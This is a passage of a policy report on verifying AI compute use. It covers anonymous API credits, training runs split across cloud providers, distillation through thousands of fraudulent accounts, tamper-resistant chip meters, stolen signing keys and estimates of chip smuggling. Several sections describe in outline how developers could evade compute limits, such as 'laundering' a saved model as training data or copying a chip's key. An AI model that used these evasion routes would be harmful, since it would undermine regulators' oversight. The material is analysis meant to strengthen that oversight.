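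This is essentially the offline coin of Chaum and colleagues, with the message's hash in place of the shop's random string. Their coin exposes a cheat's account number so that the bank can pursue them. The rate-limit nullifier instead exposes a key to money already on deposit, so a cheat can be punished without anyone knowing their name.

Because anyone can claim the deposit of a customer who reuses a ticket, customers can claim their own. Suppose the provider collects its earnings from the contract after every ten calls. In the later discussion of *ZK API Usage Credits*, one commenter points out that a customer could make nine calls, reuse a ticket on purpose and try to claim the deposit before the provider does. If this worked, the customer would get nine answers for free. Another participant had suggested holding claimed deposits for a while so that the provider could dispute them. This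 would probably help, but Crapis and Buterin still need to specify how and when the provider collects its money.

It's also doubtful whether a paid API needs the penalty. Another commenter argued that most providers are happy to receive any number of requests from people who pay for each one, and that forfeitable deposits suit free services that want to discourage spam. This seems right for a single provider with one up-to-date list of nullifiers, because it won't answer a request that reuses a ticket anyway. The penalty would be more useful where several servers accept tickets before they can compare their lists. Crapis and Buterin also propose a separate deposit that the provider could destroy, but not keep, if a customer broke its content rules.

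### The flaw in the refund total

In the basic design, the proof for the 496th call has to check 495 signed refunds, and every further call makes it longer. Crapis and Buterin therefore offered a variant in which the customer keeps one encrypted total, E(R), instead of a pile of refunds. One way to build it is

E(R) = R × G + b × H

where G and H are public points on an elliptic curve and b is a random number that hides R. The provider can add a refund r by adding r × G. It then signs the new total without learning what it is.

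The commenter omarespejel, a former machine-learning engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, found that this variant destroyed customers' anonymity. The customer sent E(R) to the provider in the open with each call. The provider couldn't read the total, but it had signed the same E(R) at the end of the previous call, so it could follow a customer from one call to the next by matching the two values. In a short simulation, the commenter recovered every customer's full chain of calls from the provider's log.

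To fix this, the customer adds another random multiple of H before each call. This makes E(R) look completely different while R stays the same, and the customer proves in zero knowledge that the total hasn't changed. Crapis added this step to the specification. The provider's signature must also remain usable after the change, which ordinary signatures don't allow. The commenter suggested blind signatures or BBS+, which is related to the signatures in Anonymous Credit Tokens.

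Crapis also removed parallel calls from this variant for now, because the total changes only when a call finishes. The repaired variant works much like an Anonymous Credit Token, in that the user makes one call at a time and gets a newly signed hidden balance after each. The main difference is that the money is held in a contract rather than by the provider.

### Fixed prices instead of refunds

The same commenter proposed dropping refunds. Customers would choose a maximum answer length from a short list, such as 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and a similar length class for the prompt. They would pay a flat price for the combination, whether or not they used all of it. Providers would no longer have to sign refunds or customers prove them, and all requests in the same class would look identical on the bill.

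Flat prices also remove the need to trust the provider to refund the right amount. With refunds, the provider reports what each call cost, and an anonymous customer who disagrees can't easily complain without giving up anonymity. A dishonest provider could return a little less than it owed, which would be especially hard to detect when it charges for reasoning the customer never sees.

The commenter estimated that customers would pay about 20% to 40% more because they would buy tokens they didn't use. This means they would use between 71% and 83% of what they buy, which is plausible for routine jobs such as summarising emails but much less so for difficult questions. Another participant in the *ZK API Usage Credits* discussion put the extra cost for their own use at roughly 100 times. Some services require a budget of more than $5 to cover the largest possible answer, while their average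 request costs about a cent. The participant also noted that a model may use 100 reasoning tokens on one problem and 100,000 on another, and the customer can't tell which in advance.

Neither figure comes from a measured sample of customers, but both could be right for different kinds of work. A provider could sell short answers at fixed prices and use refunds for long reasoning tasks, but it would have to run both systems.

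### Whether there is a market

Several people responding to Crapis and Buterin questioned whether anyone would use the system, and one said there was no market for it. On this view, people who care about privacy will run models on their own computers, and hiding a customer's identity achieves little if the provider can still read the prompts. Many large companies already keep their data with Google or Microsoft and would gain little from hiding their AI requests from those firms. Providers that must identify customers under tax or money-laundering rules may not be able to accept anonymous deposits.

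The argument about home computers is the easiest to answer. One commenter estimated that the hardware to run a leading model costs about $50,000, and most people would leave it idle for much of the day. Ordinary computers will probably run today's best models eventually, but data centres will presumably have better ones by then. The argument about prompts is stronger. In reply, a participant pointed out that the protection can fail partially. If a provider managed to link 80% of someone's requests, the other 20%, perhaps on a different subject, would remain anonymous, whereas with an ordinary API key the provider can link all of them.

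The identity rules are a smaller obstacle than they seem, at least for Anonymous Credit Tokens, because a provider can collect a customer's name and card details when it sells the credits and still be unable to link later requests to that sale.

The claim that customers want anonymous credits is harder to defend. Chaum wrote in 1992 that electronic cash could be in widespread use by the middle of the decade, and his company DigiCash had already equipped copiers, cafeteria tills and coffee machines in two Amsterdam office buildings to accept it. But most people came to pay online with cards and accounts that record every purchase. One developer in the discussion described a service that also puts convenience ahead of anonymity. Customers pay once and then identify themselves with the same digital wallet for each request, so the provider can link everything they do. The code took 290 lines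 and was finished the same day, and the developer says customers want the continuity.

Companies may adopt anonymous tokens first for access control, where they help the provider as well as the customer. Apple announced in 2024 that Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, would rely on single-use credentials based on RSA blind signatures. Apple's servers can check that a request is authorised without learning who sent it. These credentials don't charge the user or measure computation.

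Websites have a similar reason to be interested in anonymous credits because of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online for their users. Thousands of agents may reach a website from the same AI company's servers, so blocking one attacker may also block all the honest users. With anonymous credits, the site could limit or exclude a single user without identifying anyone. Schlesinger reported at an IETF meeting that Cloudflare and Google were exploring using Anonymous Credit Tokens to limit agents' requests, and that the makers of Chrome and Firefox were looking at how websites might use similar technology.

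Cloudflare has built a demonstration in which an agent receives three credits from a pizzeria and spends one each time it fetches the menu. Developers at Zeko, a blockchain project, have built a demonstration of most of Crapis and Buterin's proposal. They left out the rate limits and the penalty for reusing a ticket, which would have made the system more complex and the proofs slower to produce.

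## Adding up use that is split across accounts, providers and chips

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to a model, and a limit on API use usually applies to a customer. None of the meters described so far measures all of a model's compute or all of a customer's API use. A cloud company counts what one account rented, a chip counts its own operations, and an API provider counts the requests that reach its servers. Someone has to add these counts together, and anyone who wants to stay under a limit has a reason to make that difficult by splitting up their use. Regulators call this structuring, a term from banking, where customers break up a large deposit so that the bank won't report it.

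### One training run at several cloud companies

The customer with 10,000 chips at 40% utilisation reaches the 10^25 FLOP threshold on day 29. If it moves to a new cloud company every ten days, each of the three companies records about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, too little to trigger even the warning that Egan and Heim suggest at 50% of the threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers record the rate of use as well as the total. At 4 × 10^18 FLOP a second, the customer would cross the threshold within a month, and each company can see this on the first day.

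Recording the rate doesn't help much if the customer uses all three companies at once. Each company sees about 3,300 chips for a month, which is a third of the rate and a third of the total. This used to be a poor way to train a model, because the chips needed very fast links between them. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe newer methods in which each site trains its own copy of the model and the copies exchange results only occasionally, often cutting traffic by as much as a factor of 500. The copies of one such model, INTELLECT-1, synchronised over the internet every 38 minutes. A provider could look for regular bursts of data to the same outside addresses, but the developer could lengthen the interval to hide the pattern. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* concludes that training across many small sites costs more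 than training in one place, but not enough to stop a well-funded developer.

Heim and colleagues reply that a well-chosen threshold makes structuring (splitting a run across providers to stay below the threshold at each) impractical. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much compute as the one before. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer of the next one would need more than ten providers, and few companies can supply that much compute. This argument is good when applied to the largest runs, but a run slightly above the threshold needs only two providers. Tens of models are expected to cross the EU's threshold, so many runs could be in that range.

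Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more optimistic about catching split runs. They propose a detection method based on what cloud companies can realistically observe, and find that it works in the evasion scenarios they analysed. Kryś and colleagues recommend this research but call it preliminary, and expect detection to be difficult unless providers share information.

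### What providers would have to share

At a minimum, a regulator would need a short record for each large customer, giving the customer's ultimate owner, the chips and hours rented, the peak rate and the dates. Deciding which records belong together is much harder than adding them up, because three customers with different names and directors may be one developer, so an accurate total depends on reliable identity checks.

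Even perfect identity checks would show total compute use for each owner, not for each model. To show that three clusters worked on the same run, providers would have to compare network records and find that the clusters were exchanging data. Those records reveal more about a customer's business than an invoice does. Heim and colleagues want a technical system that lets providers compare such information without exposing it. They also warn that sharing details of customers' training runs may raise antitrust problems, since the providers compete with one another.

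National borders add further difficulties. The European Court of Justice has struck down two successive arrangements for transferring personal data from the EU to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that for customers in allied countries, American providers could report to the customer's own government, which would exchange some information with the US government. Lu argues in *Compute Monitoring* that forcing providers to hand over users' data may be an unconstitutional search in the United States, particularly if the users have encrypted it. Reporting only total chip-hours would probably raise fewer objections than handing over the evidence needed to link clusters.

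Under the more modest proposal in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, the US Department of Commerce would collect figures twice a year on how much compute cloud companies were renting to each region of the world. An unexplained rise could be a sign of structuring even if no single customer had crossed a threshold, though the figures wouldn't identify who was responsible.

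### Thousands of accounts at one API company

Splitting API use is much easier than splitting a training run, because each request is separate and the accounts don't have to communicate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes large-scale splitting used for distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

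That is an average of roughly 700 exchanges per account, which would look normal for a busy office worker. But Moonshot used hundreds of the accounts, so those must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

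Anthropic linked the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and, in DeepSeek's case, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Other companies that had seen the same activity confirmed some of the links. Anthropic had to investigate to reach the total of 16 million because the billing system recorded the individual counts but not which ones belonged together.

A customer may also split its use across several AI companies. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI name six companies that they say spread their requests over AI developers' own APIs, cloud platforms and resellers that obscure who the user is. They say software switches to another route if one is blocked. The agencies advise AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers to compare their records. OpenAI,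 Anthropic and Google already share information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Keeping a joint total for every customer would be a much larger step.

A provider may be able to limit the damage from distillation without adding up a distiller's use across accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports that new methods have cut the data harvested by around 90% to 99%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts, but it also restricted access to Claude's reasoning, which the distillers particularly wanted. That restriction protects the model however many accounts a distiller has. A regulator applying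 a numerical limit still needs someone to add up the use across accounts.

### Runs in stages and disguised outside data

Chip meters could add up use split across several cloud companies better than the companies' own records can. In Petrie and Aarne's design, a log of past computation travels with the data from chip to chip. If a developer trained one model on metered chips at three companies, the logs would merge whenever the sites exchanged results. None of the companies would have to show its records to the others.

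Issued licences are less useful for adding up split use. The issuer can easily total the licences it has granted to each owner, but if two front companies trained one model together, each would appear to have used only half the compute.

A developer could evade the travelling log by loading data that has no log. They could stop a run just below the limit, save the half-trained model, restart the chips to clear their counters and load the saved model as if it were new training data. The second stage would then look like a separate, smaller run. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering" and propose either auditing outside data or enforcing a delay before chips can use it.

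The auditor inspects samples of the outside data, checks where they came from and signs a statement that people, not an earlier training run, produced the data. The data counts as explained if its hash matches the one in the chip's log.

Sampling could work well against a crude attempt to hide a saved model in training data. A training set of 17 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, is 68 terabytes. A saved model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes, or 0.3% of the size of the training set. An auditor who looked at 1,000 random samples would have about a 95% chance of finding part of the model. But if the developer had hidden the model in tiny variations across millions of photographs, every sample might contain a piece of it and still look like an ordinary photograph.

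Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of data in without an audit or delay, provided that the log keeps a running total. The right allowance depends on what the chips are doing, because one that suits a chatbot would be too generous for a training cluster. A chatbot that receives a million requests a day, each 3,000 tokens long, takes in about 12 gigabytes of text a day, which would add up to the size of the saved model in 17 days.

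The other defence is a delay, which doesn't require anyone to read the data. The chips accept outside data only with proof that its hash existed some months earlier. The proof could be an auditor's statement or an entry in a public blockchain, whose dates are very hard to falsify. Developers can wait that long to use ordinary training data, but they also have to wait if they want to continue from a saved model.

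Petrie and Aarne give an example in which chips halt at 10^26 FLOP and outside data has to wait three months. They calculate that reaching 10^27 FLOP in stages would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. But ten runs have only nine gaps between them, so the waiting comes to 27 months. The runs themselves also take time. If each run lasts t months, the total for n runs is

3 × (n − 1) + n × t

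On 100,000 chips at 40% of an H100's peak, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29 days, or 0.95 months.

| Intended total | Runs | Gaps | Waiting | Waiting and running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 1 | 3 months | 4.9 months |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 | 4 | 12 months | 16.8 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | 10 | 9 | 27 months | 36.5 months |

The figure of 30 months is therefore too high for the waiting alone and too low for the whole project on a cluster of this size. It would be right if each run took about nine days, which would need roughly 320,000 chips. The argument still holds, since even 27 months is a long time. However, the first row shows that a developer could double the limit with a single three-month wait.

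The chips don't have to be idle during the wait either. With month-long runs and three-month gaps, a developer could rotate four models through the same cluster. But the developer would lose time relative to its competitors. Ansari cites an estimate that frontier training compute doubles about every six months, which would mean a 23-fold increase over 27 months. Falling that far behind would be a strong deterrent in an open race, but a weaker one under a treaty that holds everyone to 10^26, because a cheat would then be competing only with models that had stopped growing.

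For parts of a training run that happen in parallel, Petrie and Aarne suggest a delay of a few seconds could be enough. This seems too optimistic for the methods Kryś and colleagues describe. If the sites exchange results every 38 minutes, a five-second delay lengthens the training by about 0.2%. The delay would have to last many minutes to make much difference, but a chip that answers customers' questions can't hold each question for that long.

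### A total for each anonymous customer

Anonymous credits are designed to be unlinkable, so the provider can't add up what any one customer has used. Such credits would have made Anthropic's investigation much harder. Shared payment cards would still show up when customers bought credits, but the provider couldn't connect those purchases with later requests. It would still see tens of thousands of similar prompts and could refuse to answer them. Internet addresses might link some of these requests, unless the customers hid their addresses. But after finding one suspicious request, the provider could no longer look up everything else the same account had asked.

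A cap on purchases or deposits restores some control, but with a cap of 1,000 credits a month, 24,000 false identities could still buy 24 million credits a month. The cap limits people only if each person can have just one identity.

An authority could check a person's passport and then issue a single anonymous credential. Each month, the person's wallet would use the credential to claim an allowance and reveal a nullifier, a value derived from a secret and the month. A second claim in March would produce the same nullifier, so the provider would refuse it. April's nullifier would be different, and the provider couldn't link it to March's.

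This gives the provider a guaranteed maximum for each person's use but not the amount used. The provider can comply with a rule that sets a limit, but not with one that requires it to report its heaviest users. To get an exact monthly total for each person, the provider would need them to keep the same pseudonym all month, which would let it link all of their requests from that month.

A customer could also claim an allowance from each of ten providers. To prevent this, the providers would have to share one list of nullifiers, which brings back a central record, though one without names. People could also rent out their credentials. The deposit in Crapis and Buterin's design partly discourages this, because anyone who knows the secret key can take the money. But the owner could keep the key and pass on other people's requests, much as the reseller networks already do. One company can also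 own many others, and a limit of one credential per person doesn't determine how many credentials those companies should have.

### Whether compute is still the right thing to count

Even an exact compute total for every model would be an imperfect guide to what the model can do, and it would grow less reliable as training becomes more efficient. Ansari quotes Sastry and colleagues' observation that developers can reach a given level of performance with less compute each year. A fixed threshold therefore exempts increasingly capable models. Fine-tuning is another gap, because it typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, and so many people do it that regulators could hardly keep track.

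Distillation can transfer abilities with very little compute. If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's account had involved 5,000 tokens and a model with 100 billion parameters, generating them would have taken about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.16% of the EU's threshold. Those sizes are assumptions, but even a model ten times as large would have reached only 1.6%. The NSA, CISA and FBI make a similar point about money, calling DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation.

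A developer can also do this with its own models. Ansari describes a loophole identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, in which a company trains a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a smaller model that learned from it. Two rules for counting the teacher's training compute don't measure how much the smaller model learned from it. The European Commission lets developers leave that compute out of the smaller model's total, while Petrie and Aarne's algorithm would include all of it, because its log covers everything that contributed to a result. Under the algorithm, a small model trained on even one of the teacher's answers could appear to have used more than 10^25 FLOP.

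Compute used after training also matters. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^13 FLOP to write 100 tokens of reasoning and 2 × 10^16 FLOP to write 100,000. The longer reasoning may solve a problem that the shorter reasoning can't, but the model's training compute is the same in both cases. Heim and colleagues point out that a count of inference compute can show how widely and how fast someone is running a model. A regulator would need a separate rule to use that count.

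Kryś and colleagues caution against concluding that the amount of compute no longer matters. Large companies can adopt efficient methods too, and they have far more chips, so they will probably continue to build the most capable models. This supports using a compute total to decide which developers to examine first, but not assuming that every model below the threshold is safe. Ansari concludes that regulators will have to keep adjusting compute thresholds and eventually add tests of what models can do.

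How accurate the total has to be depends on what it is used for. If it is only used to select models for closer examination, cloud companies' records may be good enough even with an error of 30%. If a treaty limits compute itself, the total determines whether a country has broken the treaty, and a missed cluster could matter a great deal.

An inexpensive experiment could show which records are good enough. One team would train a small model on 24 H100s, eight at each of three cloud companies, under three company names. In 29 days at 40% utilisation, the chips would perform 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, just over a mock threshold of 2 × 10^22, but each cloud company would see only 40% of the threshold. The team would start from a model saved in an earlier run and collect some of its training data through several hundred API accounts. Other teams would run unrelated jobs that looked similar, and some would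 share a reseller or a payment service with the first team.

Investigators would then try to work out which jobs and accounts belonged together and how much compute the model had used. They would start with bills and identity records, then get network records, and finally get logs from simulated chip meters. Repeating the test with anonymous credits would show how much harder the credits made it to connect accounts. If the investigators could get within 30% of the true total from bills and identity records alone, without wrongly combining innocent customers, there would be little reason to build new chips for domestic rules. If they succeeded only with the meter logs, the case for new hardware would be much stronger. If they failed even with those logs, lawmakers would need rules that don't depend on a total.

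## Tampering with meters, stolen keys and diverted chips

A company has physical control of the meters inside its AI chips. It can open a chip in a laboratory and, if the first attempt ruins it, try again on thousands of others. Customers can't directly alter a cloud provider's records, but they can lie to the provider, employees can falsify the records, and outsiders can break into them. The records also omit chips that smugglers deliver to unknown warehouses. These weaknesses are the second main point of disagreement between supporters of local meters and supporters of central records, after the splitting of use.

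### Seals that leave traces and chips that destroy themselves

O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-evident if an inspector can quickly and cheaply see that someone has attacked it. Such a device does nothing to stop the attack. A tamper-responsive device reacts by itself, for example by deleting its keys when someone opens the enclosure. "Tamper-proof" would mean that no relevant attacker could afford to break in. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best enclosures available today.

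Tamper evidence can be as simple as a seal and a camera. A more elaborate method is to build a fine conductive mesh into the enclosure wall and derive the chip's signing key from the mesh's electrical properties. Drilling through the mesh changes those properties, so the chip can no longer recreate its key or sign anything. A tamper-responsive enclosure measures the mesh continuously, on battery power if necessary, and can act within milliseconds. It may erase the keys or destroy the chip, either by discharging a capacitor through it or by igniting a thin layer of reactive particles on its surface.

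Traces of tampering are enough for verifying past work, because a certificate loses its value once an inspector finds that someone has opened the chip that signed it. A developer that wants to hide a lot of computation has to open a lot of chips. If it opens 100 of its 10,000, an inspector who examines 300 at random has about a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. A binding limit on future use needs an enclosure that responds to tampering, because an owner who no longer minds being caught could break every seal and start the forbidden run the same day.

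Self-destruction makes false alarms expensive. If each chip gave one false alarm in 100 years, a cluster of 10,000 would lose 100 chips a year, or about $3 million at $30,000 a chip. That seems bearable next to the 466 interruptions Meta had in 54 days, but the false-alarm rate is a guess, because engineers haven't tested such enclosures extensively on AI chips. The closest existing products protect small cryptographic processors. Petrie and Aarne found four with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though researchers broke an older IBM model.

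### Companies, non-state groups and states

Ansari argues that it makes little sense to ask whether a meter is tamper-proof without saying who is attacking it.

Commercial companies trying to avoid licence fees or reports would mostly attack the software, by altering firmware where secure boot is weak or exploiting mistakes in the licence check. Signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can prevent most of these attacks. The risk that someone will talk also limits how many people a company can safely involve, but dozens of employees still took part in Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which Petrie and Aarne cite as a precedent. The cars' software recognised official tests and cut emissions during them. Researchers exposed the fraud by measuring exhaust on the road, much as an inspector might check a chip's count against an independent power meter.

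Well-funded non-state groups in permissive countries could physically attack selected chips. They might use commercially available equipment to infer secrets from a chip's power use or disturb its voltage while it checks a licence.

States can edit individual circuits and reverse-engineer whole chips. Ansari thinks this would be too expensive to repeat on thousands of chips, and worries more about a state planting a flaw in the design or at the factory, which would affect every chip. Petrie and Aarne point out that a treaty's members might help design the device, which would give them a chance to plant one. They also describe a case that weakens Ansari's argument about expense, in which a government openly breaks a treaty and puts thousands of specialists to work on the device. If the specialists found a flaw in its software, they could use it on all the country's chips.

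In 2025, several university teams used physical access to defeat the confidential computing in current server processors, and Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to resist such attacks. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia doesn't claim that its version resists sophisticated physical tampering either. This limit is reasonable for a cloud service in a guarded building, but a meter needs stronger protection because the person holding the chip has a reason to attack it.

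Ansari proposes a standard like the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA), whose inspectors use seals, cameras and visits to detect the diversion of nuclear material. Under this standard, cheating should cost companies and non-state groups more than complying, and an attack by a state should leave evidence that someone can find later. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would similarly probably need some combination of cameras, on-chip devices and inspectors, and it requires owners to switch off any chips that these methods can't adequately check.

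This is a sensible standard, but inspections of declared sites can miss secret ones. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the IAEA's early reliance on inspecting known facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Seals on declared chips would not reveal undeclared ones either. Inspectors would also have less time to react than in the nuclear case. A large cluster can finish a frontier training run in a month, so an annual inspection might find the broken seals eleven months after the developer had copied the finished model elsewhere. Tamper evidence deters a state only if inspections are frequent or cameras cover the time between them.

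### The damage from a single failure

| What fails | What the attacker gains | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's meter | About 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP of uncounted work a year | All other meters still work |
| One chip's private key | Any number of false statements in that chip's name | Cancelling the chip's certificate, once someone notices |
| The issuer's private key | Valid licences for every chip that accepts the key | Requiring several signers; using different keys for different batches |
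| One provider's honesty | False records for any of its customers | Customers' invoices, payments and power bills |

A single disabled meter hardly matters, since an H100 running for a year at 40% of its peak speed performs about 0.1% of the computation needed to reach the EU's threshold. A copied device key is far more dangerous. O'Gara and colleagues describe how an owner could load it onto a second chip in another country, so that the second chip would respond to location checks as if it were the first.

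The key could do even more harm in Petrie and Aarne's scheme for counting FLOP across chips, in which every chip relies on the signed logs it receives. A forger with one valid key could apparently move the results of a 10^26 FLOP run from unmetered chips into the metered system with a log that recorded almost no work. Random inspection is a weak defence, because an inspector who examines 300 of 10,000 chips has only a 3% chance of picking the one the forger opened. Deriving the key from the enclosure helps, because opening the enclosure then destroys the key.

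A stolen issuer key would do the most damage to a licensing scheme, because the thief could unlock any number of chips without touching their hardware. The public key in Petrie's security blocks is permanent, so chips already sold would accept the thief's licences for as long as the chips worked. A firmware update could change the key in Petrie's earlier design, but a smuggler wouldn't install the update.

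Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign each licence, which protects better against key theft than dividing chips into batches with different keys. If a million chips were split into 20 batches, a thief with one batch's key could still unlock 50,000 chips. At 40% of an H100's peak speed, those chips would perform 10^25 FLOP in six days. If the issuer lost the key, every chip would stop for good, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each backup gives a thief another target.

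Recovery is much easier with anonymous API credits. A thief with the issuer's key could create credits that the provider couldn't tell from real ones, and the provider might notice only when customers had spent more credits than it had sold. But the provider checks the credits on its own servers, so it can change the key the same day. It would then have to compensate honest customers without knowing how much each had left.

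A dishonest provider with 100,000 chips could leave a whole frontier training run out of its records. Sending the regulator a nightly hash of the log wouldn't prevent this, because the entries could be false when first written. But the provider would probably have to involve more people than a thief with a copied key, who can act alone, because its electricity bills and the customer's payments would have to match the false records.

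### Thousands of small locks or one strong one

Petrie's security blocks and the guarantee processor in the flexHEG design deal with physical attack in opposite ways. Petrie wants to stop a secret billion-dollar project from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. If each chip has 10,000 blocks and the attacker has to disable half of them, unlocking 10,000 chips would take 50 million alterations. At an hour per alteration, 100 machines would need 57 years. Even if each alteration had a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip intact, fewer than one chip in a hundred would survive all 5,000.

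Attacking guarantee processors takes one successful break-in per enclosure. For 10,000 chips, an attacker needs 10,000 break-ins if each enclosure holds a single chip, but only 139 if each holds a rack of 72.

These figures favour the blocks, but they hold only if an attacker has to defeat each block separately. Someone who learned to forge a licence could unlock every block of the same type at once, so Petrie would mix several types. An attacker might also run useful calculations through parts of the chip that no block controls, so Petrie calls for an audit of the finished layout.

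Ansari doubts that Petrie's 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for defences against power analysis and voltage attacks. Such defences took up considerable space in smartcards and payment terminals. A guarantee processor can have much stronger defences because there is only one to protect.

The blocks can also only stop a chip, not certify what it has done. A chip could have both blocks to make it useless if smuggled and a guarded processor to sign statements about its work, but this would mean paying to develop both.

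### Estimates of chip smuggling

The main evidence against relying on central records comes from American export controls, under which companies and officials already try to track AI chips after sale. Estimates of how many restricted chips have reached China range from a few hundred to more than a million, largely because researchers counted different things.

The lowest figures come from C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit whose September study used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At the universities' price of about $30,000 a chip, those shipments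 would contain around 440 more. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named and says its findings almost certainly understate the total, so the study is better evidence of the routes than of the amount.

Its third route is harder to interpret. C4ADS cites press reports that Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and says that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. That figure covers all the company's imports, so it doesn't belong in the smuggling total. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips (*Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, The Korea Times, 2026). He conceded that others had smuggled computers containing Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after some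 of its inspections were blocked, and the Justice Department is investigating.

Larger estimates are meant to include undocumented smuggling. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases to estimate the number of chips smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) started from indictments and investigative reporting, which point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents (other chips converted into H100s by performance), and then allowed for undetected cases. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis models where chips go after production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*, but it hasn't published the number of chips behind its estimate.

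| Estimate by | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| C4ADS | 56 chips, plus shipments worth $13.4 million | 2023 to January 2026 |
| CNAS | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, median about 140,000 | 2024 |
| Epoch AI, from known cases | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, median 660,000 | To the end of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, from trade records | More than $3 billion, through Malaysia alone | 2024 and 2025 |
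| SemiAnalysis | Chips drawing over 1.5 gigawatts, perhaps 1.5 million | "Recent years" |

Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket". In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a spokesperson put the diversion in recent court cases at less than half of one percent. Court cases cover only smugglers whom prosecutors have caught. Even half a percent of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips is about 100,000, enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in a month if they all matched the H100 and worked together. Epoch AI's figure of nearly 300,000 is the best supported of the large estimates because it comes from specific cases.

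The cases also show how central checks fail. American prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro sent $510 million of Nvidia-based servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas in their place. According to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*, the smugglers allegedly used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald write that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. In written testimony to Congress, Allen cites an investigation that found smugglers had copied the serial numbers of missing servers onto others because they knew an inspection was coming. GZERO Media reports that local salespeople, who have an incentive to keep selling, often carry out these inspections.

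In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren asked the Commerce Department to stop relying on such assurances and send its own people to check buyers in person. Independent inspectors would help, but a replica could still fool them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest switching on a sample of the chips and checking their signed attestations, which a dummy server couldn't produce. Central inspectors would then depend on a key inside the chip, which someone might extract.

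### Chips that nobody has on record

A provider has no invoice for a smuggled chip, and the chip's meter, if it has one, sends no readings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

Those chips are harder to find from outside when the site is smaller. A program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample, but missed all four below that size. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s, which can reach the EU's threshold in 29 days. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner is actively concealing them.

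Smuggling, which supporters of local meters sometimes cite in their favour, is an argument only for chips that need a licence to run, not for chips that merely count use. Even a licence requirement would not stop the chips that smugglers have already delivered. Petrie and Aarne also point out that if a meter is added after manufacture, a smuggler can divert the chip first.

### Tests that would settle the question

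Avellar and Grunewald describe an inspection scheme that could replace much of the guesswork about chip smuggling. The US government would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. Staff would check that the chips were genuine and return them. The burden on owners should be small, since one study of 1,056 data-centre GPUs found that operators already replaced about 0.45% of them a year. The government would first need a register of chips and their owners.

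If diversion is below half a percent, as Nvidia suggests, a worldwide sample of 1,000 chips should have fewer than five missing. Epoch AI's median estimate is very roughly 3% of all frontier chips, which would mean about 30 missing from the sample. A result near five would strongly support central records, while a result near 30 would mean that those records miss enough chips for several frontier training runs.

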